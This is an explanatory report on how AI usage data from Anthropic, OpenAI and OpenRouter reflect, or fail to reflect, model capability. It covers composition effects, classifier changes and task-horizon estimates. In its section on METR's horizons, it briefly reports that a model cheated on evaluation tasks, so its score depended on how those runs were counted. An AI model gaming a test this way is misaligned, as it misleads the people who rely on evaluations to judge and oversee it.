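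The most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%). About a third of conversations produced conversational outputs such as explanations and guidance, another third produced written products such as documents and presentations, and about a sixth produced code and other technical work.

A sixth is much less than computing's share by occupation, about 30% at the time. The two figures may not cover exactly the same products, and they also measure different things. If a programmer asks why a database query runs slowly and gets a paragraph of explanation, the conversation counts as a computing task by occupation and as an explanation by output. The output labels are a better measure of how often people have Claude write code, but these figures leave out Claude Code, where a great deal of the code is written.

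The mix of outputs depends heavily on why people came:

| Purpose | Commonest outputs, as a share of conversations with that purpose |
|---|---|
| Work | documents and reports 20%, explanations 9%, email drafts 7%, analyses and summaries 6% |
| Coursework | documents and reports 21%, explanations 20%, educational materials 11%, academic papers 6% |
| Personal | explanations 25%, recommendations 22%, documents 6% |

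More than 80% of the conversations that produced creative writing, recipes or guidance were personal, while 82% of those that produced database queries were for work. Plans and strategies were more evenly divided, at 44% work and 49% personal. The work plans included business plans, and the personal ones included travel itineraries and workout schedules. Because the personal share of Claude.ai use had risen by seven points over the winter, a rise in recipes or a fall in database queries would be hard to interpret without separating work from personal use.

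Only one edition has these labels so far, so they can't yet show change. They could become useful for tracking capability, because some outputs, such as a working app or a finished presentation, require more of a model than a chat answer does.

### ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of ChatGPT, written by economists at OpenAI and several universities. It covers the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. To see what people used it for, the economists had a model classify messages from a sample of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025.

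Three topics made up nearly 80% of use: practical guidance (such as tutoring and how-to advice), seeking information, and writing. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that seeking information grew from 14% to 24% of messages over the period, and writing fell from 36% to 24%. Technical help, which includes programming, mathematics and data analysis, fell from nearly 12% to about 5%. Computer programming alone accounted for 4.2%.

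The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in a year. Work messages more than tripled over that year, but non-work messages grew about eightfold. Writing was the most common use among work messages, at 40%. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies 49% of all messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing.

OpenAI's Signals series continues this record into 2026, again for consumer accounts only. The first release, in February, used 100,000 conversations and found that the share of work messages had declined steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and other use followed the same trend in the first quarter of 2026. Creating written and visual material was still the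 leading use at work but had lost share to more specialised tasks, and health-related documentation and information retrieval were among the fastest growing. Writing as a topic also continued to decline, falling to 21% of requests by September 2026, according to Rijo.

By contrast, multimedia's share of use has grown. This category covers making, analysing and finding images and other media. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) calls it the fastest-growing use and puts it at 7.8% of messages worldwide, and at more than one in ten in Brazil and Colombia. OpenAI connects the increase to the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. This is the closest the consumer data comes to showing a new ability changing what people use models for, but the share had been rising since the start of the year, so the new image model can't account for all of the increase.

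Individual users also make more kinds of requests over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorted messages into 53 kinds and found that, six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many kinds as in their first 28 days. They were also sending 50% more messages a day. The count of kinds is cumulative, like Anthropic's count of occupations, so occasional unusual requests would raise it even if people's habits stayed the same.

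### What the consumer record leaves out

The October 2026 release of OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the series probably underrepresents business and technical use because it excludes enterprise accounts and Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much is missing by measuring Codex's share of the output tokens (the word fragments that models generate) from Codex and ChatGPT combined in the four weeks to 11 June 2026.

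| Users | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% |

Among individual accounts, fewer than one user in a hundred used Codex, but they generated about a sixth of the tokens. The average Codex user got at least 20 times as many tokens from it as a typical active user got from ChatGPT. Codex therefore looks negligible or large depending on whether one counts users or tokens. Both counts are valid, but tokens include a lot of code and intermediate steps that nobody reads, so they are a poor measure of how much work people had the models do.

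Software made up the largest share of Codex tasks in all three groups. People used Codex to write, check and understand code, and to configure and operate applications. Within OpenAI, people also used it for research, planning, recruiting and sales. As technical users have taken up Codex, some of their work has probably moved out of the consumer data. That would lower coding's share of the consumer data even if OpenAI's customers as a whole were doing more of it.

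### OpenRouter

Developers use OpenRouter to reach hundreds of models from different companies, so its records allow comparisons that one company's data don't. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, focusing on the 13 months to November 2025. Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by the end of the period.

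That is by far the largest shift in any of these records, but its size is uncertain. OpenRouter began tagging tasks consistently only in May 2025, so the 11% starting point is less reliable than the later figures. The tags come from about 0.25% of prompts, sent by users who had agreed to the analysis in return for a discount. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. Programming prompts often exceeded 20,000 tokens, or roughly 80,000 characters, so the classifier would have read only about 1% of such a prompt. With a coding agent, that opening might be the agent's standard instructions rather than the user's request.

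Measuring in tokens also gives programming more weight. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. If programming made up half of all tokens and each programming request used three to four times as many tokens as any other, it would make up only 20–25% of requests. Longer programming prompts could also raise programming's share of tokens over time without any increase in programming requests. The average prompt grew about fourfold, from around 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, mainly because of programming.

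Different companies' models attracted very different work. Programming and technology together made up more than 80% of the tokens that went to Claude. Coding fell to roughly 18% of tokens for Google's models by late 2025, and the rest went to translation, science, general knowledge and other topics. Roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of tokens for DeepSeek's models, while programming made up 40–60% for Alibaba's Qwen. Across all open models, whose weights anyone can download, roleplay accounted for about 52% of tokens and programming for 15–20%. The researchers suggest that looser content filters make open models attractive for fiction and fantasy, which has little to do with how capable the models are.

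Category names can mislead here too. About 80% of the tokens in the "Science" category were about machine learning and AI, rather than fields like physics or biology. Science made up more than half of the tokens for OpenAI's models early in 2025 but less than 15% by the end of the year, when programming and technology had reached 29% each. The models are very unlikely to have become worse at science in those months.

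OpenRouter still publishes rankings of models by tokens. In the list with data to 9 September 2026, a preview of Tencent's Hy4 came first with 19.7 trillion tokens, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with 12.9 trillion. Eight of the top ten were from Chinese companies, two of the ten were free versions, and none was a Claude model. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) cautions that the list measures adoption rather than quality, and that it doesn't cover the whole market or use of a developer's own API.

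### How far the records disagree

Coding's share ranges from about 4% to more than 50% across platforms, and higher still for Claude on OpenRouter.

| Platform | Period | Unit | Category | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer | mid-2025 | messages | computer programming | 4.2% | UNU |
| Claude.ai | Nov 2025 | conversations | computing occupations | 34% | Anthropic |
| Claude API | Nov 2025 | prompt-and-reply records | computing occupations | 46% | Anthropic |
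| OpenRouter, all models | Nov 2025 | tokens | programming | over 50% | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| OpenRouter, Claude only | May–Nov 2025 | tokens | programming and technology | over 80% | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| OpenRouter, Google only | late 2025 | tokens | coding | about 18% | Aubakirova and colleagues |

The gap in coding's share between ChatGPT and Claude.ai is probably mainly due to their different users. ChatGPT had spread to a tenth of the world's adults, while Claude was popular with programmers. Definitions explain part of the gap, since Anthropic's computing category is broader than programming, but ChatGPT's whole technical-help category came to only about 5% of messages and about 10% of work messages. Counting messages instead of conversations is an unlikely explanation because it would tend to raise coding's share of ChatGPT use.

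Three of these records cover the same family of models, Claude, in the autumn of 2025. Coding and related work made up about a third of conversations on Claude.ai, nearly half of the records on Anthropic's own API, and more than four fifths of Claude's tokens on OpenRouter. Differences in Claude's ability can't explain much of this variation, but the customers, products and ways of counting also differ. The mix also varies by product among scientists using Claude for research. Data analysis made up 33.7% of their Claude sessions but 48.1% of those in Claude Code, EconoTimes reports.

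The trends also differ by platform. During 2025, programming's share rose steeply on OpenRouter, while computing's share edged up on Anthropic's API and drifted down from its March peak on Claude.ai. On ChatGPT, technical help's share fell by more than half in the year to mid-2025. Someone who saw only one of these series could conclude that people were using AI for code much more, slightly more, or less. The series can all be accurate because each covers only one platform.

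Adding up the published records would not produce a complete record of AI use either. OpenAI's consumer series and Anthropic's figures for Claude.ai both leave out most of the coding that people do through agents. OpenRouter's data leave out customers who go directly to a model developer and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines, which Aubakirova and colleagues note is especially common with small models. Microsoft's Copilot study and Google's ATLAS cover other products, and each uses its own categories.

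Combining the records also requires knowing how much of total use each platform handles. Suppose there were only two services, with coding making up 4% of use on one and 34% on the other. Coding's overall share would be 7% if the second service handled a tenth of all use, and 16% if it handled 40%. The published shares aren't enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth, because they are based on messages for one service, conversations for another and tokens for a third.

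## Why does a task's share rise or fall when capability has not changed?

Usage shares add up to 100%, so a domain's share rises only when its use grows faster than total use. A domain can therefore lose share even while people use models for it more, as happened with work on ChatGPT.

A task's share can rise or fall because the mix of users, products or tasks changes, even when nothing changes within any group. This is called a composition effect, and it can change averages too. Anyone using shares as evidence of capability has to estimate how much of a change comes from the mix.

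### Separating the mix from the rest

Suppose all use divides into groups, such as new and established users. Each group g has a weight w(g), its fraction of all conversations, and a share s(g), the fraction of its own conversations that belong to the domain. The overall share is the sum of w(g)·s(g) over the groups. Between two dates it changes by

Δs = Σ s̄(g)·Δw(g) + Σ w̄(g)·Δs(g)

Here Δ means the later value minus the earlier one, and a bar means the average of the values at the two dates. The first sum is the effect of the changing mix, and the second is the effect of changes within the groups. Together they equal the total change.

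A hypothetical chat app has 1,000 conversations a week, 400 of them about coding. The company launches a coding agent, and 150 of the coding conversations move to it. The app now has 250 coding conversations out of 850, so coding's share has fallen from 40% to 29%. An advertising campaign then brings in new users, who add 500 conversations a week, none about coding. Coding's share falls again, to 250 out of 1,350, or 19%. People still bring all 400 coding conversations to the company's models, 250 in the app and 150 in the agent.

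| Group | Weight before | Weight after | Coding share before | Coding share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established users | 100% | 63.0% | 40% | 29.4% |
| New users | 0% | 37.0% | 0% | 0% |

The mix part is the established users' average coding share, 34.7%, times the 37-point fall in their weight, which gives −12.9 points. The within-group part is their average weight, 81.5%, times the 10.6-point fall in their coding share, which gives −8.6 points. The two add up to the full drop of 21.5 points.

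The 8.6 points reflect established users moving some of their coding to the agent, a separate product that the app's data don't cover, rather than losing interest in coding with the model. If the company counted the agent's 150 conversations too, the coding share of established users would be 40% at both dates and the within-group part would be zero. A within-group change is therefore what remains after separating the groups that someone thought to separate. Better models may explain part of it, but so may anything else those groups leave out.

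Anthropic did a similar calculation in June 2026 to compare products. It rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much decision-making people left to Claude. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork. About a third of the gap came from the different mix of outputs, and the rest came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they wanted the same kind of output.

### Coding moves to other products

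The example's first step resembles what happened to Claude.ai. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic described coding as moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sampled traffic. It is unclear how much coding moved, because Anthropic's February figures for computing are inconsistent.

A change in the occupation codes may explain the discrepancy. Anthropic notes that February's 35% share uses the 2019 version of the codes, while earlier reports used the 2010 version. If the reported 18% fall since August uses the newer codes for both dates, August's share under them was about 43%, and the drop was nearly eight points instead of one.

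On the API, agents also change what counts as a task. Claude Code splits a coding job into many smaller API calls, and Anthropic's classifier labels each one separately, with no record of which calls belong to the same job. If an agent fixes a bug in 30 calls by reading files, editing code and running tests, that job has 30 chances to enter the API sample, whereas on Claude.ai it might have been one conversation. If a later version of the agent makes 60 calls because it checks its work more often, coding's share of the API will rise even if programmers don't give it more bugs to fix. The calls also fall into different task categories. Anthropic gives this as the reason the top ten tasks' share of API traffic stayed roughly flat despite the influx of coding.

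The same people use different products for different work. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* reports that software development is a small share of Cowork use, because developers write code in Claude Code and use Cowork for the communication around that work. Both products run on Claude models, so coding's small share of Cowork use is poor evidence that Claude is bad at coding.

Migration may still have something to do with ability, since programmers probably wouldn't give whole jobs to an agent that usually failed.

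### Newer and more casual users

The February 2026 sample overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which Anthropic says brought many first-time users. The types of request whose users were newest, on average, included writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting food for a party. Those whose users had been around longest included AI research, managing versions of code, revising manuscripts and raising money for startups.

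These newcomers probably explain less than half of the winter's seven-point rise in personal use, from 35% to 42% of conversations. Anthropic found that personal use made up 44% of conversations among the newest users and 38% among people who had signed up a year earlier. Replacing every year-old account with a new one would therefore raise personal use by only about six points, and the actual change in the mix of users over three months was presumably much smaller.

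The fall in coursework explains some of the remaining rise in personal use. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations. If the numbers of work and personal conversations had not changed, this would have raised personal use to 38% and work to 50%. Work stayed at about 46%, so personal use also grew relative to work.

Early adopters may always have been more technical, and people who found Claude unhelpful may have left before Anthropic took its sample, so experience may not explain the differences between new and established users. This matters for judging whether people learn to use Claude better, but much less for interpreting usage shares, because a wave of casual users will lower coding's share whether or not they later take up coding.

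New users also affect the average task wage, which is easy to mistake for a measure of how difficult the work people bring to Claude is. Anthropic assigns each O\*NET task the average hourly pay of the US workers who do it. For example, calculating the moisture or salt content of food is assigned $26.15, the average for food science technicians. According to PPC Land's *experienced claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*, the average on Claude.ai fell from $49.30 in January 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026, by which time the API average had risen to $50.70.

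Because the wage table is fixed, this average can change only when the mix of tasks changes, not when people bring harder versions of the same task. If the extra casual questions matched tasks that pay $30 an hour, about 7% of conversations would be enough to cause the whole fall. Anthropic attributes the fall mostly to simple factual questions and to coding moving to the API. Moving well-paid coding tasks from Claude.ai to the API could lower Claude.ai's average and raise the API's, even if nobody's work had changed.

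Anthropic's study of Claude Code estimated the value of each task by comparing it with freelance job postings, a measure that can detect changes within a kind of work. Over seven months, the estimated value of a task rose by about 25% on average, and it rose in almost every kind of work. A shift from one kind of work to another can't explain the increases within each kind, but a change in who was doing the work could.

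### Holidays, weekends and tax day

School holidays caused some of the winter fall in coursework's share. Anthropic found that the share fell by 12 points in countries where most students were on break and by five points where schools were in session. If those two groups of countries cover nearly all use, holidays caused only about two points of the overall seven-point fall. The other five could reflect the arrival of casual users, or a difference between November and February within the school term.

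The calendar is a less convincing explanation for education's rise during 2025. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) put educational tasks at about 11% of Claude.ai conversations in March and 12% to 13% in August. Many students in the northern hemisphere are on holiday in August, which should have lowered the share.

A task's share can also change with the day of the week. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that personal use made up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Even Claude Code's mix changed, with less API debugging and more work on games and trading software at weekends. This should not have affected the comparison between November and February, because both samples ran from one Thursday to the next. But Anthropic now publishes monthly figures, and May 2026 had ten weekend days while June had eight.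 If traffic were the same every day, with personal use at 35% on weekdays and 49% at weekends, its share would fall from 39.5% in May to 38.7% in June without anyone changing their habits.

Deadlines can have much larger effects on small domains. Anthropic found that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on the average day in May. They stayed about as high on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. Claude's ability at tax had obviously not risen and fallen within those few days. A one-week sample that included the two high days and five ordinary ones would show tax at three times its usual share. The next edition, sampled in another month, would show a sharp fall.

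### The "directive" share in 2025

The best-known apparent trend in Anthropic's data concerned "directive" conversations, in which people hand over a task with little back-and-forth. Anthropic counts these as automation, along with "feedback loops", in which people hand over a task and comment as needed. It counts conversations as augmentation when people learn something, refine work together with Claude or ask for feedback on their own work. A few percent of conversations fit neither category.

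| Sampled on Claude.ai | Directive | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024–Jan 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| Aug 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| Nov 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |
| Feb 2026 | – | – | 53% |

In September 2025, Appel and colleagues reported the rise from 27% to 39% under the heading "Directive automation is accelerating". This was the first edition of their report in which automation exceeded augmentation. They suggested that people needed fewer follow-up requests because better models were getting things right the first time. They also thought people might have become more confident in delegating, and acknowledged that the user base might have changed.

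They checked two other explanations. Directive use had risen across a wide range of occupational categories, so a different mix of tasks was unlikely to be the cause. They had also switched the model that classified conversations, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, so they ran the older model on the August data too. The rise in directive use was still significant, but automation came out at 45% instead of 49%.

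Automation had risen by eight points since January, so the four-point difference from changing the classifier could account for half of the rise, if the January figure is comparable with Sonnet 3.7's results. The change of classifier may also be why automation overtook augmentation. With automation at 45% and about 4% of conversations in neither category, augmentation would still have been ahead, at about 51%.

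By November the directive share had fallen to 32%. Anthropic found that the shift was broad and came mainly from people refining work together with Claude. It suggested three new features as possible causes: file creation, memory that lasts between conversations, and Skills, which let users customise how Claude carries out a workflow. It concluded that the trend was still towards automation, but slower than it had appeared from the August spike. However, Anthropic had changed classifiers again, and the four-point fall in automation was the same size as the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 when they classified identical data.

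Claude is very unlikely to have become less capable between August and November, since Anthropic had released the newer Sonnet 4.5 by then. If the directive share can fall by seven points while models improve, its earlier rise of 12 points is weak evidence that models were improving at that time.

The evidence also goes against the idea that people delegate more as they gain experience. In February 2026, users who had signed up at least six months earlier were 8.7 points less likely than newer users to use Claude in a directive way, according to PPC Land. Anthropic said this went against its hypothesis from the year before. Given this gap, an influx of beginners should raise the directive share, but even replacing every experienced user with a beginner would add only 8.7 points. Beginners alone therefore could not have caused the 12-point rise in 2025 unless the gap was wider then.

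Abuse can also affect the figures. Appel and colleagues suspected that a notable fraction of Utah's usage in August 2025 came from coordinated abuse, and the state's directive share was much higher than average. Their checks suggested that the suspected abuse was not driving their results.

Automation made up about three quarters of API records in November 2025, but its share had fallen sharply by February 2026. PPC Land attributes the fall to how workflows are classified. Another possible cause is that Claude Code, in which a programmer often steers the agent, grew as a share of the traffic.

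### Features, prices and usage limits

New features can produce large relative changes in small categories. Appel and colleagues found that searching databases and other sources grew from 0.03% to 0.49% of Claude.ai conversations between early 2025 and August, after Anthropic added web search in March. Internet and library research grew from 0.003% to 0.27% after the company launched a Research mode in April. These features made the product more capable, but the model itself may have been no better at judging a source than it was in February.

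Appel and colleagues also compared the cost and use of different tasks on the API. Among tasks with similar characteristics, a task that cost 1% more had 0.29% less use. Without that adjustment, higher prices seemed to go with more use. Computing tasks, for example, cost over 50% more than sales tasks but were far more common, presumably because they were worth more to customers. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and it compares different tasks at one time rather than the same task before and after a price change.

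If the estimate is right, halving the cost of one task would raise its use by about 22%. If that task had 10% of all use, its share would rise to about 12%. If every task responded equally, halving all prices would leave the shares unchanged. A general price cut should therefore change the mix less than a discount on one product or a new model that needs fewer tokens for one kind of work.

The evidence on usage limits is indirect. Among paying Claude.ai users in February 2026, 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational tasks used Opus, Anthropic's most capable model class at the time. Anthropic suggested that some people chose the cheaper Sonnet for simple tasks to avoid reaching their limits, and that students might be especially careful. Limits should also affect which tasks people bring to Claude, because some tasks use far more tokens than others. In Anthropic's June data on work conversations,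 building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. One app therefore uses as many tokens as 15 or more explanations. A tighter limit would probably reduce app-building's share of conversations, and a looser one could raise it, making it look as if Claude had become better at building apps.

### Which corrections are possible

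Absolute counts would show whether a domain is shrinking or only growing more slowly than the rest. Growth in message numbers made the falling share of work on ChatGPT easy to interpret. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) describes files with raw counts as well as percentages, but the counts cover only a sample. Anthropic's November 2025 sample had a fixed size, so its count of roughly 340,000 computing conversations adds no information to the 34% share. A developer that wanted to keep its traffic secret could still publish growth relative to a base month.

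Following a fixed group of users would remove the effect of newcomers but not the effect of learning, and people who stopped using the model would drop out of the group. Anthropic's comparison of new and established users covered different people in one week, so it can't show how anyone's use changed. Rutgers University's panel of ChatGPT users is better suited to tracking such changes.

Combining data from all of a company's products would account for migration between them, if the company also published each product's total traffic and counted jobs the same way in each. Anthropic's June 2026 release separates chat and Cowork from the API, which makes movement between them easier to notice. But the API data have also been incomplete, as Appel and colleagues drew their August 2025 sample from customers who made up only about half of the API's use.

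Even a large change in a task's share can come from a change in the classifier, so it matters to use the same one throughout. Between early 2025 and August, Appel and colleagues found that tasks involving new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of Claude.ai conversations and debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%, which they thought might reflect more reliable models. Most of the rise in new code came from one O\*NET task, "write new programs or modify existing programs", which also covers changes to old code. Within debugging, one version of the task of modifying software to correct errors rose from 2.5% to 3.8%, while another fell from 4.8% to 2.7%. Users had little apparent reason to switch between two such similar tasks, so the classifier had probably changed how it chose between them. Only Anthropic can rerun an old classifier on its private conversations. OpenAI kept the classification instructions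 for its consumer series unchanged, which is a partial substitute.

Comparing the same month in different years would remove most seasonal effects. Anthropic's continuous sampling is too recent for this, and the first comparison of two tax seasons will need data from spring 2027.

Outsiders can already correct for changes in the mix of countries, because Anthropic has published Claude.ai usage by country since its August 2025 sample. At that time, coding made up over half of use in India and about a third worldwide. Suppose its share were 50% in India and 33% everywhere else. If India's part of all conversations grew by five points, coding's worldwide share would rise by about 0.8 points even if its share stayed the same in every country. Using countries as the groups in the formula would remove this effect. Anthropic's privacy rules limit this correction because they require minimum numbers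 of conversations and accounts for each combination of country and task. The correction should work for coding in large countries, but not for a rare task in a small one.

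## Do success rates, task lengths and delegation in real use track capability?

Usage shares show what people ask models to do but not how well models do it. If models went from getting tax returns wrong to preparing them correctly, the share of conversations about taxes might not change. Since late 2025, Anthropic has had Claude answer further questions about sampled conversations, including whether the task succeeded and how long a person would have needed to do it without AI. The answers track capability more closely than usage shares do, but they depend on Claude's reading of the transcript and on which tasks users chose to bring.

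### Judging success from a transcript

For its November 2025 sample, Anthropic asked Claude whether it had completed each task successfully. The researchers tested several versions of the question against human ratings, and a simple one did better than a detailed one. Claude rated 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records as successful.

Requests about managing everyday life succeeded 78% of the time and software development requests 61%. This is weak evidence that Claude was better at helping with everyday life, because the software requests were longer tasks by Claude's estimate. They would have taken a person 3.3 hours on average, compared with 1.8 hours for the everyday ones. Failures are also easier to see in software. Code that doesn't run produces an error message, which the user may paste into the conversation, whereas someone who follows a poor exercise plan may never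 return to report the problem.

METR (2026) had a similar problem when it had GPT-5 judge 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff. The judge tended to count a task as successful if the user quit without objecting. It read one transcript at a time, so it also missed cases where someone opened a new session to retry a task that had failed.

Anthropic added a stricter measure of success for its study of Claude Code. A session is a "verified success" only if Claude judges that the user achieved their aim and the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved code change that matches the work, or the user's explicit approval. Among sessions in which people in software occupations produced code, 34% were verified successes and 89% were at least partly successful. Because the rate depends so much on the definition, a single success rate means little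 by itself. A change in the rate is more informative if the definition stays the same, but a version of Claude Code that ran tests more often could still raise the verified success rate without writing better code.

### Estimating how long a task would take

The method for estimating human time comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Claude reads a conversation and estimates how many hours a suitably skilled professional would have needed without AI. The researchers tested different wordings of the question on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share, and the resulting estimates correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a log scale. The estimates are therefore consistent across wordings, but they could still be systematically wrong.

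To check the accuracy of Claude's time estimates, the researchers used 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects whose developers had estimated how long each task would take and then tracked the actual time. They scored how well each set of estimates ranked the tasks by length, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and the developers 0.50. A second score used log-transformed times and also measured how well the estimates matched the tasks' relative lengths. The gap was wider there, with Claude at 0.46 and the developers at 0.67. Claude saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt made little difference.

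Claude overestimated how long short tasks take and underestimated long ones, so a horizon in estimated hours may be far from the same horizon in real hours. If the estimates were right for one-hour tasks but grew only with the square root of the true time, a task Claude estimated at 3.5 hours would really take about 12. Claude also tended to overestimate overall, which would make the real time shorter than this example suggests.

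METR got better agreement by giving its judge a summary of the whole session, including the code changes. On 34 transcripts with human estimates, the judge's estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the human ones on log-transformed times. The judge was usually within a factor of two or three, and its estimate was usually the longer one. But the human estimates were guesses, mostly by people about their own work, rather than recorded times.

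Both of these checks cover technical work. Anthropic estimates that the average legal task on Claude.ai would take a person 1.8 hours, but there is no comparable set of recorded times for legal work to check this against. The averages also depend on how they are calculated. The average task was estimated at 1.4 hours in Anthropic's 2025 study and 3.1 hours in its January 2026 report, which used nearly the same question. The earlier study took the median time for each O\*NET task before averaging, which reduces the influence of a few very long conversations and may explain much of the gap.

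### The effective task horizon

Anthropic used both judgments to imitate METR's time horizon with real conversations. It plotted the success rate for each O\*NET task against the estimated time a human would need, then fitted a straight line. The effective task horizon is the time at which that line crosses 50%.

| Measure, late 2025 | What counts as an attempt | 50% point |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | one prompt and one reply | 3.5 hours |
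| Claude.ai | a whole conversation with a user | about 19 hours, by extrapolation |
| METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | an agent working alone on a fixed software task | about 2 hours |

The API figure looks close to METR's, but the two methods have little in common. METR gives an agent a self-contained problem in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, lets it take many steps, and scores the result automatically. An API record may be a single step in the middle of a longer job, in any field, and Claude judges the outcome. Since each method could easily be off by a factor of two, the agreement may be partly luck. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that if the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is larger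 than the gap between the API figure and METR's, 3.5 versus 2, which is a factor of 1.75.

The API figure also depends on how the tasks are weighted. Across all API records, the success rate was 49% and the average task length was 1.7 hours. If every record counted equally, a straight line fitted to the data would pass through that point. Because success falls with length, the line would cross 50% below 1.7 hours. Anthropic's line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours, presumably because rare O\*NET tasks count as much as common ones in its fit.

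The 19-hour horizon for Claude.ai is much less certain, because it comes from extending the line well beyond most of the data. If the overall averages (67% success at 3.1 hours) lie on the line, success falls by about one percentage point per hour to reach 50% at 19 hours. A decline of 1.5 points per hour would instead put the horizon at about 14 hours, and a decline of 0.75 points would put it at about 26.

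Still, success clearly declined more slowly on Claude.ai than on the API. Anthropic attributes the difference to conversation breaking a long task into shorter ones. The user reads a draft, notices a mistake and asks for a correction, so the horizon measures what a person and a model can do together. If users became better at spotting mistakes, the horizon would rise even if the model didn't change.

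People also avoid tasks they expect the model to fail, which could raise the success rate in usage data considerably. According to METR, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, it would succeed 50% of the time overall. Users who had learned to avoid the tasks it always failed would see a 75% success rate from the same model on tasks of the same length.

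### METR's horizons since then

Time horizons on METR's fixed tasks have risen quickly. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released soon after taking its sample, reached about 5 hours. The Decoder reports 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview. By then METR was running out of hard tasks, and in May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR (2026) found that its estimate of the time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The estimate was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

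In November 2026, METR published results from a test suite with longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now have time horizons of about a human work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

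The same proportional increase in task length can add a little difficulty or a lot, depending on the starting length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than 2-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The same problem would presumably affect horizons estimated from real use.

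The average length of tasks on Claude.ai did not show the rise in capability that METR measured. Between November 2025 and February 2026, METR's time horizon for the newest Claude model rose from about 2 hours to 5 and then 12. Anthropic found that the average estimated human time for a Claude.ai task fell by about two minutes over the same period. Casual users were arriving and coding was moving to other products, so the people who stayed may well have been attempting longer tasks.

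### Better models and flat success rates

Success rates can also fail to show an improvement. In the following hypothetical example, a new model is better than the old one at both short and long tasks, and users respond by giving it more long ones.

| | Success on short tasks | Success on long tasks | Mix of tasks brought | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 40% | 75% short, 25% long | 70% |
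| New model | 90% | 55% | 40% short, 60% long | 69% |

The old model's observed rate is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%, and the new model's is 0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 55% = 69%. The formula for separating changes in the mix from changes within groups applies here too. The shift towards long tasks lowers the success rate by 13.1 points, and the gains within each task length raise it by 12.1, for a net fall of one point. If users had kept the old mix of tasks, the new model would have succeeded 81% of the time.

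Anthropic acknowledges that, because of this effect, more capable models may show no improvement in its plot of success against task length. Splitting tasks by length helps only if the tasks of each length stay equally hard. People who once asked for a routine four-hour report might now ask for a four-hour analysis of messy data, and the success rate for four-hour tasks could stay flat even as the model improved. Success rates were lower in countries where people wrote more sophisticated prompts, possibly for the same reason. Anthropic suggests that educated users may attempt harder tasks.

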